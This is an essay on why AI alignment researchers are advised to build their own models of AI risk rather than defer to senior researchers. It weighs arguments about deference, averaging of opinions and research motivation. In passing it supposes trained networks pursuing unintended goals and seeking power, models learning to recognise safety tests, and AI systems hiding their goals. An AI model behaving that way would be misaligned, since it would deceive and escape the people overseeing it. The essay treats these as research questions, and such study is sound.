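# Why alignment researchers are said to need their own models of AI risk

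## What it means to have one's own model of AI risk

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to detect when they don't. Much of the field worries less about today's systems than about future, more capable ones, which might acquire aims of their own, pursue them, and cause irreversible harm, even human extinction. People who enter the field are repeatedly advised to work out for themselves how AI could cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it, rather than just take the answer from senior researchers.

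In most sciences, it would be strange to advise newcomers to form their own model of why their work matters. A new biochemist can trust that her protein matters, because experiments will soon correct most of her mistakes. Alignment researchers can't run the experiment that matters most, because the systems they worry about don't exist yet. They learn a lot from testing current models, but someone then has to argue that the results apply to much more capable systems, which might notice the test and change their behavior. A realistic trial of the worst case would also cause the harm it was meant to study. So beliefs about whether and how future AI will be dangerous still rest largely on argument, and people who have spent years on the arguments disagree.

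### From a worry to a model

Having one's own model of AI risk means having an account of how AI could cause catastrophe and what would prevent it, and being able to explain and extend that account. Researchers in the field usually call this an "inside view". In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a clear argument that starts from reasonable beliefs about the world and reaches a conclusion such as "working on AI Safety is important" without relying on anyone's authority. Nanda contrasts this with deference, which is believing or doing something mainly because a trusted person believes or recommends it.

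His own views are a good example. At first he thought, roughly, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can) seems scary because intelligence is important and smart people think this matters. Later he could explain the risk step by step. Engineers train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little at a time to improve its score on some measure. The trained network may itself be an optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser") that searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one its designers were scoring. A system with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, since power helps with most goals.

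The later version is a threat model, a specific causal story of how an AI system comes to do great harm. Nanda lists the major claims he was still taking on trust from others when he told it: that AGI will arrive at all, that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) will produce it, that mesa-optimisers are a real phenomenon, and that the incentive to seek power exists. Suppose an experimenter showed that trained networks hardly ever develop goals different from the ones their designers scored. Someone with the threat model would know which step the finding undermines and could start to ask whether some other route leads to the same harm, whereas someone with only the early version would have to ask the smart people whether they are still worried.

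The advice covers prevention as well as the threat model. For a researcher, prevention means having a theory of change, which is the chain of steps by which a piece of research is supposed to reduce the risk. Given Nanda's story, an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what goes on inside neural networks) might reason that if people could read a network's goal from its internals, they could catch a bad goal before anyone used the system. Not every researcher has a theory of change. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) recalls asking an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful systems easier to align if it went as well as possible, and finding that the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

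A person can have their own model and still defer to others on parts of it. Nanda puts thinking for oneself and deferring on a spectrum. People begin by deferring, and slowly replace "smart people think so" with something more detailed, including a more detailed picture of where they still defer and why. Shlegeris compares this to using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a step that the author hasn't proved yet, so the author can see whether the whole proof would hold and fill in the gaps later. Shlegeris wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in their own reasoning. Someone who has written down "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence) can still believe it, and now has a better idea of what news should change their mind.

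No serious advocate of the advice asks for a model in which nothing is taken on trust. Even forecasting when AGI will arrive draws on economics, chip manufacturing, machine learning and international politics, and probably nobody is an expert in all of them. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is much warier of deference than Nanda's post, but it also says that deference is often necessary. It recommends that newcomers assume they are already deferring on many important questions, whether or not they have noticed.

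### The forecasters' inside view

The term "inside view" is confusing because psychologists used it first and meant something else by it. In the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a person takes the inside view of a project by thinking through its details, and the outside view by ignoring the details and looking at how similar projects went. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays an average of ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

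Forecasters use "inside view" almost as an insult. Nanda says they mean relying on human intuition that is terribly calibrated. In that sense, advising people to form an inside view of AI risk would be advising them to make a well-known mistake.

People have since used "inside view" to mean many different things. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he remembered people calling an inside view, including having a detailed causal model, having any model at all, drawing on expertise in a subject, and deferring to the few people one trusts most. The advice to newcomers warns against that last practice. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive appears both on this list and on his list of outside views. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using both terms.

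A person's own model of AI risk can rely heavily on statistics about how earlier technologies turned out, as long as the person can explain why those technologies are the right comparison. That is hard to do for AGI because there are no past AGIs to count. One forecaster compares AGI to the invention of agriculture, another to television, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis".

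### Two opinions in one head

Someone who has built their own model still has to decide how to treat the opinions of people who disagree with it. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, distinguishes an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe based on their own evidence and reasoning, which can include reasons they learned from others but not the fact that others agree or disagree. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others believe. *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted word for what each person thought before factoring in the others' opinions.

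An independent impression is a judgment that a person can reach by hunch. They need a model to explain that judgment and apply it to a new case.

Aird's independent impression, based on the arguments alone, is that it's plausible that humanity is more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct, and that people should give dystopian outcomes more priority. Most others who have thought hard about these risks don't seem to agree, so his all-things-considered view moves some way towards theirs. He uses that view to make research and career decisions, but he still tells people his independent impression, labelled as such.

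He does this to avoid an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. In Nanda's example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a bit sceptical of Alice, but he joins because he sees that two people now believe in it. Charlie then sees three believers and thinks he has three independent opinions to go on, when he has only Alice's.

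A person can hold two opinions on the same question. Jurors do this when a judge tells them to disregard a video obtained without a warrant, and they reach a verdict on the remaining evidence, whatever they privately believe. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, makes this comparison and describes a case in which the opinion a person has overruled turns out to be useful. Ash belongs to a five-person logic team that answers by majority vote. She works out one answer, then peeks at the sheet of Violet, the team's best player, and sees the opposite. She should now think that Violet is probably right, but that doesn't necessarily mean she should vote for Violet's answer. Suppose Violet is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75% of the time, independently. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time. One player copying Violet doesn't change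 that, but if two copy her, she controls three of the five votes and the team is right only 90% of the time.

Emrik, a commenter on Aird's post, thought it hard to keep the two opinions apart for long, since what a person's peers believe almost certainly influences what that person finds plausible.

### What the model is a model of

People who argue about whether researchers need their own models sometimes mean different things by "model". A model might be a view of whether AI threatens a catastrophe, and by what route. It might be a view of which research agenda would help most. An agenda is a set of related problems that people pursue for a shared reason. Interpretability is one agenda, and training AI systems on human feedback is another. Or a model might be a view of how to make progress within one agenda, such as which experiment to run next and which odd result deserves a month of work.

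A person can have one of these without the others. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, mostly shows in the daily work within an agenda. Nanda points out that pure mathematicians need it just as much, and that in some areas of AI safety a person can do good research without reducing the risk of catastrophe. By 2022 he had joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, unsure whether it was the best option. He was forming clearer views of the work and of why it might help, but he had big gaps where he was confused or deferring to others.

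Some mistakes also take much longer to discover than others. A researcher with a wrong idea about a network's internals can often find out within weeks by running an experiment. A poor choice of research agenda may take years to show, and a wrong belief about whether AGI will be dangerous may not show until somebody builds AGI. This matters for deference because one of Nanda's tests for whom to trust is how much feedback they get from the world. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, since mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. By that test, a newcomer has good grounds to defer to an experienced researcher about experiments, but weaker grounds to defer about AGI risk. However, the newcomer's own model of AGI risk gets no more feedback than the researcher's.

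### Where the advice comes from

Shlegeris published his post in May 2020 to explain the thinking behind a workshop he had run that February. His version of the advice is mild. He wanted researchers to think through the whole path from their work to a good outcome, but he wanted it to be acceptable to act on an argument without having verified every step.

In his career *FAQ*, Rohin Shah (2021), who works at Google DeepMind, advised alignment researchers in particular to build a detailed model of AI risk and look for solutions by thinking about that model. He also made a distinction relevant to who needs this advice, between research leads, who set research directions, and research helpers, who carry out projects that other people have proposed and need less experience to do so.

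Nanda's post followed in February 2022. He had heard the message repeatedly during two years of entering the field, and had found it incredibly stressful. That August he published a second post, with exercises for breaking a large claim about AI into smaller ones. By then or soon after, the advice was widely accepted. *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, an answer in an online FAQ, calls it "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers and extends it to policymakers and grantmakers. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants to answer from their own internal model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others.

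A 2026 post contains a stricter version of the advice. It discusses people on short research fellowships who do not feel confused about AI risk, though its writer suspected they should. The standard is to be able to rebuild the case for danger from scratch, without appealing to authority. The more modest practical goal is for fellows to explain at least one threat model to a smart person outside the field by the end of the fellowship.

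Advocates have several reasons for all this. The one Nanda cares about most is motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he regards that as a fact about personal psychology. Four other reasons are claims about research itself, and argument and evidence can count for or against them:

- A researcher with a model of the risk chooses better problems to work on.
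- Such a researcher notices sooner when a line of work has stopped making sense.
- People who have built their own models come up with original ideas that people who defer would miss.
- A field whose members think independently is less likely to settle on a few hypotheses that nobody has examined.

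## The case that researchers need their own models

Someone can think newcomers need their own models of AI risk and still agree that senior researchers are more likely to be right. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) wrote that people often wildly overrate such models. He guessed that a newcomer could pick at random one of the five alignment researchers they most admire, believe everything that person believes, and get closer to the truth than the vast majority of people who work out their own views.

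Rohin Shah replied the next day that this was mostly beside the point. The long-running debate over whether to defer to experts or think for oneself is mostly about which method gives correct conclusions more often, and Shah took no side in it. He wrote that research usually aims to add to what humanity knows, and that "this is not the same goal as arriving at correct conclusions". Someone who wants to add knowledge needs a detailed model.

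Suppose a student wonders whether training on human feedback will still work once AI systems are smarter than the people giving the feedback. She can ask five experts, average their answers, and end up with about as good a probability as anyone has. But her estimate adds nothing to what the field knows. To add something, she needs an experiment or an argument that the experts don't have, and she can't get one by copying their beliefs.

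Another commenter on Nanda's post said that the point of a model is to generalise. Copying respected people works on questions they have already answered, but not on questions nobody has. The commenter suggested starting in a direction recommended by someone you respect, then working out for yourself what is going on.

Nanda's earlier post uses a toy example to show that the most sensible belief may not make the best research plan. Ten good researchers believe ten different things, and only one is right. The sensible belief gives each of them a 10% chance of being right. But Nanda would pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and work on their agenda, because he'd get much more done. This plan is better only if progress speeds up the longer someone works on one agenda. Someone who spends a year on one agenda has a 10% chance of making a year's progress on the right one, whereas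 someone who splits the year ten ways is certain to spend about five weeks on the right one. If five weeks always produced a tenth of a year's progress, the two plans would be equally good on average. In practice, five weeks may not be long enough to learn what the open problems are.

The researcher in this example takes the whole view from someone else, though. So the example supports having a detailed model and sticking with it, and who built the model matters much less. Shah also takes parts of his own model on trust.

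As evidence, he said he could think of people with no model of their own who worked on projects that others mentored, but he couldn't think of any who had done independent research he'd call great safety work. This is one person's recollection, though he is well placed to judge. Nanda agreed that he had undersold the point for people who want to lead alignment research, and explained that he had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building.

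### Why a wrong model might still help

A newcomer's model is probably wrong in places, so it isn't obvious that it helps anyone add knowledge. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, argued that even a wrong general model is much better than none. ("LARP" is short for live-action role-playing, his term for people acting out an expertise they don't have.)

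He imagines two people walking around a dark room. One remembers where he has bumped into things, but keeps hitting the same wall in new places because he hasn't realised there is a wall. The other feels the surface, guesses that the wall continues, and plans around it. She will sometimes be wrong about where it goes, but if she reaches for the wall and finds nothing, she can revise her picture of the rest of the room.

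When readers pressed him, Wentworth gave a more technical example. An engineer whose training run is going badly might suspect that the network is stuck in a local minimum, a dip in the error that isn't the lowest point. About all he can do with this idea is restart from somewhere else and see if things improve. A second engineer might suspect that the error is far steeper in some directions than in others, so that each adjustment overshoots and bounces across a valley instead of moving along it. She can estimate the difference in steepness, look for a back-and-forth pattern in the adjustments, or switch to a training method that handles such valleys better. The results should all agree if she's right, and if she's wrong she has to rethink several related beliefs about how networks train, which is also progress. Wentworth likes the second suspicion because it connects so many things, though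 he doesn't claim that either one is correct.

People can find what works without a model of why it works. Wentworth's grandfather did reasonably well as a real estate agent for most of his life without ever asking why clients came to him. When business later slowed, Wentworth asked him, and he realised that he had met many of them through town events and politics, from which he had since withdrawn. His sales had been good enough feedback to keep him doing what worked, but he hadn't known which of his activities brought in clients.

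According to Wentworth, how much a field gets from people like this depends on three conditions:

- how hard it is to build an initial model of what's going on
- how many easy discoveries remain
- how good the feedback is, so that people can tell when someone has stumbled on something useful

When good models are scarce, many people trying things at random may produce most of the progress, provided feedback is good and easy discoveries are plentiful. This is much less likely if either is missing. Even when both are present, Wentworth expects an individual with a model to succeed more often and to apply the lessons more widely.

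Wentworth thinks the median machine learning researcher has no deep model of why things work. When a reader asked for evidence, he called it "mostly a gestalt sense" from years of dealing with people in the area, and also pointed to course syllabuses, papers, résumés and conversations. A commenter who had been to ICML, a large machine learning conference, thought that well over 5% of the papers there had deep models behind them. Wentworth agreed, and guessed 10–20%.

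Some commenters offered counterexamples. One cited TRPO and PPO, two methods for training an AI by trial and error without changing it too much at once. TRPO has the better mathematical justification, but PPO works better. Wentworth replied that his argument is about diagnosis, and that someone who just fiddles with settings would never work out that changing the AI too much at once is the problem, so they would invent neither method. Another commenter said that in alignment, training on human feedback had beaten years of more principled theory. Even if so, that doesn't show that the people who developed feedback training had no model of what they were doing.

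A third commenter had attended a well-known machine learning professor's group meetings for about six months. Almost all the professor's questions were about whether a model could be made to do something new. He was never very interested in proposals to find out why something happened, and he thought a general theory of what neural networks are good at was too hard to attempt. The commenter still considered him an exceptionally good researcher. Wentworth's conditions can explain this, because someone who wants a model to do something new finds out quickly whether it does.

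### Where alignment research stands in 2026

Some alignment researchers now work under conditions much like the professor's. An interpretability researcher can change one part of a real network and see within minutes whether the output changes as predicted. Someone building a monitor for AI agents can insert examples of bad behavior into the agents' records and count how many the monitor catches. Each new model also gives researchers something new to study, so many easy discoveries probably remain, though this is a guess. In these areas, a person with only a vague idea of how AI could cause a catastrophe can still find something useful.

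Other researchers want to know whether a safety method will hold up on a system far more capable than people, or whether such a system would seek power at all, but they have no such system to test. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, warned that it could be hard to know whether safety research had reduced the danger. Hoping to stumble on the answer is therefore a poor strategy, because a researcher who did so might not notice.

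Even the fast experiments can mislead, because a model that scores better on a test of misbehavior may only have learned to recognise the test. To choose a test that distinguishes real improvement from this, a researcher needs some idea of what the dangerous system would be like, which a general model of how networks train won't provide. Wentworth's examples are all about understanding one's field, so they support having a model of AI risk only where the research depends on one.

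That sort of model is hard to build. Nanda points out that it takes a three-to-six-year PhD to gain an expert's model of one tiny niche, and he thinks AI safety is much harder. He recommends learning by doing research and talking to people, and advises readers not to "be a monk" about it. Shah, however, says he formed his views by more or less locking himself in his room for months to read and think, with some conversations with other junior graduate students. He says the practical work he did at the time was mostly irrelevant because nobody can run experiments on AGI. Shah agrees that people who work on a topic come to understand it, but doubts that they come to understand the overall risk the same way.

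### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that newcomers who adopt a senior researcher's conclusion, instead of spending months forming their own, can't act on it well because they lack the detail that produced it.

For example, a senior researcher tells a newcomer that interpretability is the most valuable thing to work on. The newcomer soon has to choose between a method that quickly explains a network's behavior on ordinary inputs and a slower one that explains rare, strange behavior. If the senior researcher values interpretability because it might expose a hidden goal, the slower method is probably the better choice. But the newcomer was told only that interpretability is valuable, and both methods count as interpretability. Shah makes a similar point with a story about robustness research. Shlegeris marks the unproved steps in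 an argument, which is partly a way to keep track of missing detail.

Benson-Tilsen adds that people often guess a respected person's beliefs from what that person does, then adopt those guesses as their own opinions, even though the person never expressed them. If the person was acting partly for public relations, admirers may come to sincerely hold a view that the person only appeared to hold. Benson-Tilsen also thinks people who plan to defer stop looking for information, since nothing they learn would change what they do.

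Benson-Tilsen gives no cases or data for these claims about how deference works. The claim that borrowed opinions lack detail hardly needs evidence when the opinion is a single word or sentence. It's weaker when the senior person works nearby and answers questions every day, because the person deferring can then get the detail too. The claim that people who defer stop looking for information is plausible, but it could easily be false of a curious person. Benson-Tilsen approves of people who take a trusted person's opinion as a challenge to investigate. One commenter does this by deferring only about what is worth looking into. When someone trustworthy is confident of something surprising, the commenter makes a note to study whatever that person studied.

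### Motivation and practice

Researchers also have to stay motivated for years, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it's discouraging to act on an opinion without fully understanding the reasons for it. Motivation is also the reason Nanda cares about most. He thinks a research assistant or an engineer can do well by finding someone smart and trustworthy and following their recommendations, and that the main drawback is reduced motivation. Trying hard to think for himself seems to be enough for Nanda to feel fine, even if he knows his conclusions may be wrong, and he still defers a lot on big decisions.

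The same effort nearly drove Nanda out of the field. He believed he had to decide before graduating whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best, and this paralysed him. Shah, who often encourages people to build their own models, asked what fraction of them run into trouble like this. Nanda guessed maybe 40%, but warned that he mostly hears from people who found his posts helpful. The motivation argument therefore rests mainly on one person's experience, which partly supports it and partly counts against it.

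Shlegeris says it's often healthy for newcomers to defer to people who work on these questions full time. But he argues that people who only defer never practise thinking on their own, which they will need to do well once they work full time and the field relies on their judgment. By this reasoning, a newcomer's model can be worth building even if it is worse than an expert's, much as a student gains from solving a problem whose answer is in the back of the book.

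He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety came from it. In 2015 he and his friends in Stanford's student group argued constantly about the movement's basic questions and were sceptical of its organisations. The student members he was meeting by 2020 seemed less sceptical and less independent. He called this potentially very bad, "if this is indeed true", and suggested that much of the change came from the movement presenting a more uniform view than it used to.

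AI safety shows some signs of the same thing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked what mistakes the movement had made, too little independent thought was among the most common answers, though there was no consensus. These sources suggest that people defer a lot, but they don't show whether newcomers who practise early become better researchers. Shlegeris's argument depends on that assumption, which is reasonable because people learn most skills by practising them.

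Newcomers can now rely on AI systems, as well as senior people, to think for them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career scientists in every field choose questions, interpret results and develop arguments without AI until they can do these things competently on their own. Senior members of the field would judge when someone is competent.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shlegeris that some loss of independent thinking may be hard to avoid, because joining a debate takes more technical background as a field becomes professional. He also thought that coming up with new questions is even harder than questioning accepted views. If so, newcomers who practise only by looking for flaws in senior people's arguments are not practising the harder skill.

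## The case for relying on more experienced people

Shah defended having one's own model of AI risk without claiming that it leads to more accurate beliefs. But many decisions depend on accurate beliefs. A student choosing between AI safety and medicine needs to know how big the risk is, and someone who has studied the question for ten years probably has a better idea than she does. Gregory Lewis (2017) argued for a very strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He wrote that, in virtually all cases, people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person.

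Lewis's main example involves Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam ends up 80% sure that it is, and Beatrice 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. Over thousands of such arguments, he'd do better by averaging than by always leaning towards one of them. Lewis sees no reason for Adam to do anything different just because one of the opinions is his own. If Adam takes the average and then raises it because the leaves still look convincing to him, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% was already based on them.

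If each person's guess misses by a random amount, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of ten guesses has about a third of one person's error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When the others know far more than you, Lewis does not average at all, just as nobody would average the time on your sundial with the time on their atomic clock.

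A few months of study don't change this much. Lewis imagines someone who reads macroeconomics for months and then sides confidently with one school. Career economists still disagree, and an outsider would hardly change his mind on hearing that one more amateur had picked a side. The amateur shouldn't give his own conclusion any more weight than the outsider would. A newcomer who reads about AI risk for a summer and becomes sure that alignment is easy, or hopeless, is in much the same position. Nanda similarly warns that people's own models "tend to feel true a lot more than they are true". He happily defers on biosecurity to Lewis, who works on it.

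When a newcomer has an argument the experts haven't heard, Lewis's test is to show it to them. If they change their minds, the argument was as good as it seemed. If they barely change their views, it was probably weaker than it seemed, and the newcomer should be suspicious of any explanation for why the experts are all too biased to see its force.

There is some evidence that experts predict more accurately than other people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions and checking them. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. But Collins sums up the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* this way: "While experts are bad, others are worse." Simple algorithms beat both. This suggests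 that a newcomer should adopt the experts' view but hold it less confidently than they do. It's unclear how far the finding applies to AI risk, because Tetlock could check predictions against what happened, and nobody has yet been able to do that for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

Lewis also advises having little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree, as they do about AI risk. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely and explained where he thinks the pessimists go wrong. The pessimists have also worked on the problem for years.

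### Do people defer too little?

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) complained that even highly involved members of the effective altruism movement deferred on major questions, such as which career to choose, without looking into them. He thought people should defer less as they learn more, just as someone who has spent thousands of hours on cars needs a mechanic less.

Stefan Schubert replied that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that most people put far too much weight on their own beliefs, and that effective altruists have probably only partly corrected for this. He had seen critics attack long-standing practices with arguments that didn't convince him. He thought they would have done better to ask whether people who had thought about the matter for longer had seen something the critics had missed.

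Another commenter asked him for specific examples. He gave some general patterns but said he couldn't demonstrate that anyone had deferred too little, because whether a critic should have deferred depends on whether the critic was right. Claims that someone deferred too much have the same problem, because you can't show either without your own view on the question they were deciding.

Joey wrote in June 2022 that more experienced people had recommended against many organisations that by then looked enormously valuable, including Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving large sums to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud, so the FTX example now looks like a reason to have listened to the more experienced people.

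He had a stronger argument for why hours of thought are a poor guide to whom to trust. A research institute tends to hire people who already share its outlook, so their continued agreement after thousands of hours is weaker evidence for that outlook than it seems.

### Errors that a community shares

Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they've been around the movement. Richard Ngo replied that this holds except where the movement is systematically wrong. On those questions, people's opinions get worse with time, and nobody inside notices because they all share the mistake. One of his examples was AI risk. If it's not a big deal, the people who have spent the most time in the community are the most wrong about it.

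Shlegeris said that he had meant on average, that opinions in the community are obviously correlated, and asked whether anything important followed from this. The correlation matters a great deal to Lewis's argument, because averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose a mistake that everyone makes accounts for a quarter of the variance in people's errors (variance is the typical error squared). Averaging ten people's opinions would then leave 57% of one person's typical error, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. Averaging a hundred would leave 51%, compared with 10%, and adding more people could never bring it below 50%.

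A commenter, Linch, wondered whether the movement should accept this risk, as a startup does. Investors back many startups whose mistakes are unrelated, and it's fine if most fail. Ngo answered that startups are eventually tested against reality, while a movement with a mistaken belief may never fail in that way and can keep drawing resources into the wrong thing. David Manheim suggested seeking outside opinions, even if they are slightly worse on average, because outsiders make different mistakes.

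Ngo's broader complaint was that Shlegeris had only discussed deferring to other effective altruists. Advice to defer to experts isn't much use until you know who they are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives are on the way. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Someone asking about AI risk could consult alignment researchers, machine learning researchers in general, or professional forecasters, and might get three different answers. In 2022 Nanda noted that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense, and said this was worth taking seriously before devoting your life to the field.

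Lewis admits that choosing between groups of experts draws a person back into the arguments, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. He still thinks making that choice usually takes less time than studying the subject. He doesn't think his view supports what effective altruists do, and accuses them of something close to "fawning obeisance" towards a few thought leaders. He wants them to consult specialists outside the movement far more. A newcomer who followed his advice strictly wouldn't simply adopt the beliefs of the best-known alignment researchers.

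Lewis doesn't want everyone to stop building models, because then nobody would find anything new. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own unorthodox view of macroeconomics but says that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. A researcher can likewise spend years on a model while believing it's probably wrong.

### When the right answer isn't in between

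In a footnote, Lewis concedes that averaging people's estimates sometimes fails. For example, two people might want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. One learns that the first coin is heads and the other learns that the second is heads, so each says 50%. The average is 50%, but anyone who hears both answers can work out that the probability is 100%, since a person who had seen tails would have said zero.

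Emrik, who doubted that people can keep an independent impression separate from what their peers believe, gave a more general example in the discussion under Joey's post. The example uses odds, where 1:6 means one chance for and six against, or about 14%. Suppose the claim is that a certain kind of training produces AI systems that hide their goals. You and an equally sensible colleague both start at 1:6. You run an experiment and end up at 2:1, which means your result was twelve times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. Your colleague runs a completely different experiment and ends up at 1:2.

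This looks like a disagreement. You think the claim is probably true (67%) and she thinks it's probably false (33%), and the average is 50%. But she started at 1:6 as well, so her experiment tripled her odds. It's evidence for the claim, and you should triple your odds too:

1:6 × 12 × 3 = 6:1

That is about 86%, higher than either of you had thought.

Her answer would mean something quite different if she had started from different odds. Suppose she began at 2:1 and her experiment brought her down to 1:2. Then her result is four-to-one evidence against the claim, and if you see no reason to prefer her starting point to yours, you should also move from 2:1 to 1:2. If she had seen exactly the same experiment as you, she would have no new evidence to offer, and Lewis's averaging would be the better guide.

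People who work on AI risk have read many of the same things, which leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose five researchers each moved from 1:6 to 1:2 after reading the same essay. A newcomer who also starts at 1:6 and assumes each researcher had separate evidence would triple her odds five times and end up at about 40:1. She should end up at 1:2, because all five were responding to the same essay.

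Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, introduced a family of rules for adjusting your own probabilities when you learn someone else's. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a rule that, for opinions about objective chances, in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, even if you never hear what it was. It also shows that laypeople can sometimes use this rule to resolve disagreements between experts. But a newcomer can't learn from any rule how much of the experts' evidence overlaps. To find out, she has to ask them what they believed at first and what changed their minds.

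By the time she has done so, she has done much of the work of building a model. Nanda recommends this work. He would rather see someone who can explain what five leading researchers believe, and why, than someone with confident beliefs based on a fuzzy model. He advises people to understand a view before evaluating it.

Shah had trouble picturing someone who understands a view well enough to predict how its holder would respond to new evidence, but can't evaluate the view. Nanda gave the example of the belief that AGI will arrive soon. He could see how it followed if AI systems kept improving predictably as companies made them bigger, but he didn't know why people expected that trend to continue. He felt he understood the view and could defer on the missing step. Shah said that step was the part Nanda didn't understand, though he thought their disagreement was mostly about words. Still, Nanda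 had identified the missing step, which Shlegeris would call a "sorry", and could look for people with evidence about that one claim.

### Taking on someone else's view whole

Someone who defers to others about what's true still has to decide what to work on. In Nanda's example of the ten researchers, committing to one view picked at random made sense, even though that view was probably wrong.

Whether it is better to commit to one of the ten agendas or divide a year equally between them depends on how progress builds up. Suppose progress grows with the square of the time spent, because the first months mostly go on learning the tools. Someone who divides the year is then sure of a hundredth of a year's progress on the right agenda, while someone who commits has a one-in-ten chance of a whole year's progress, which is ten times as much on average. But if the easy results come first, progress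 might grow with the square root of time. A tenth of a year then produces almost a third of a year's progress, and dividing the year is about three times better on average than committing.

Nanda's example also assumes that the nine wrong agendas produce nothing of value, and that the newcomer can't learn enough from a short trial to choose between them. If spending a month on each of two or three agendas would show which was most promising, it would make sense to try them before committing to one.

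Here the newcomer needs commitment to a view and enough detail to work from, rather than independent judgment. That detail is easier to get when the person who holds the view is nearby. Nanda thinks a mentor's job is to lend people a way of thinking until they have their own. He credits ready access to Chris Olah with making him a far more effective interpretability researcher, and says one of his top priorities was to absorb as much of Olah's way of thinking as he could.

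### What the attempt can cost

Nanda began to take AI safety seriously in his final year as an undergraduate, when he had an easy alternative in quantitative finance, which he knew he'd enjoy. He later listed the beliefs that made the choice so painful, for himself and for others. One was that it's a failure ever to defer to anyone, and another was that he wasn't allowed to do safety work until he had a clear model of his own. He also believed that because everyone around him seemed confident, they must all have great models, and he just wasn't trying hard enough.

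He got out of this largely by noticing that he could go back to finance in a year or two if AI safety didn't work out. He took a year out and did three internships in a row. An OpenAI researcher also helped by telling him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them over time, just by thinking and working among other researchers.

His guess that maybe 40% of people run into trouble like this may be too high, because people who have had trouble may be more likely to write to him. It could also be too low, because people who gave up and went into finance wouldn't have been around to tell him. Even 10% would be a lot, since almost every newcomer hears this advice.

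Other people go through the whole process and still don't form a view. Ada, a data scientist in Finland, describes this in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' experience, and helped to run a national effective altruism group. For years she avoided the question, telling herself first that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway, then that other risks were more likely. Eventually she read two well-known books on AI risk and took an online course. One of the books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, made her take the risk less seriously because she found parts of it so strange.

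During the course she noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if she had avoided being caught out. She had been talking as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who knew the slang, sounded confident and changed her opinions, while her real opinions stayed the same. She also realised that she was afraid to find out whether AI risk mattered. If it did, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it didn't, the movement she loved had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave it.

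Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her. One told her that he had come to take AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. She had no settled view, and this was part of why she decided to study the question properly.

Her effort wasn't wasted, because she can now explain what's wrong with a popular argument she would once have half accepted, that a superintelligent system would obviously understand what people really meant. The course's designer replied that she was probably unconvinced largely because she applied an unusually high standard of rigour, and encouraged her to keep applying it. But she also wrote that until she knew how important AI safety was, she wouldn't let herself care about it, only about estimating its importance. If the risk is as serious as many of her friends believed, spending several years this way means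 losing a lot of work that someone with her skills could have done to reduce it.

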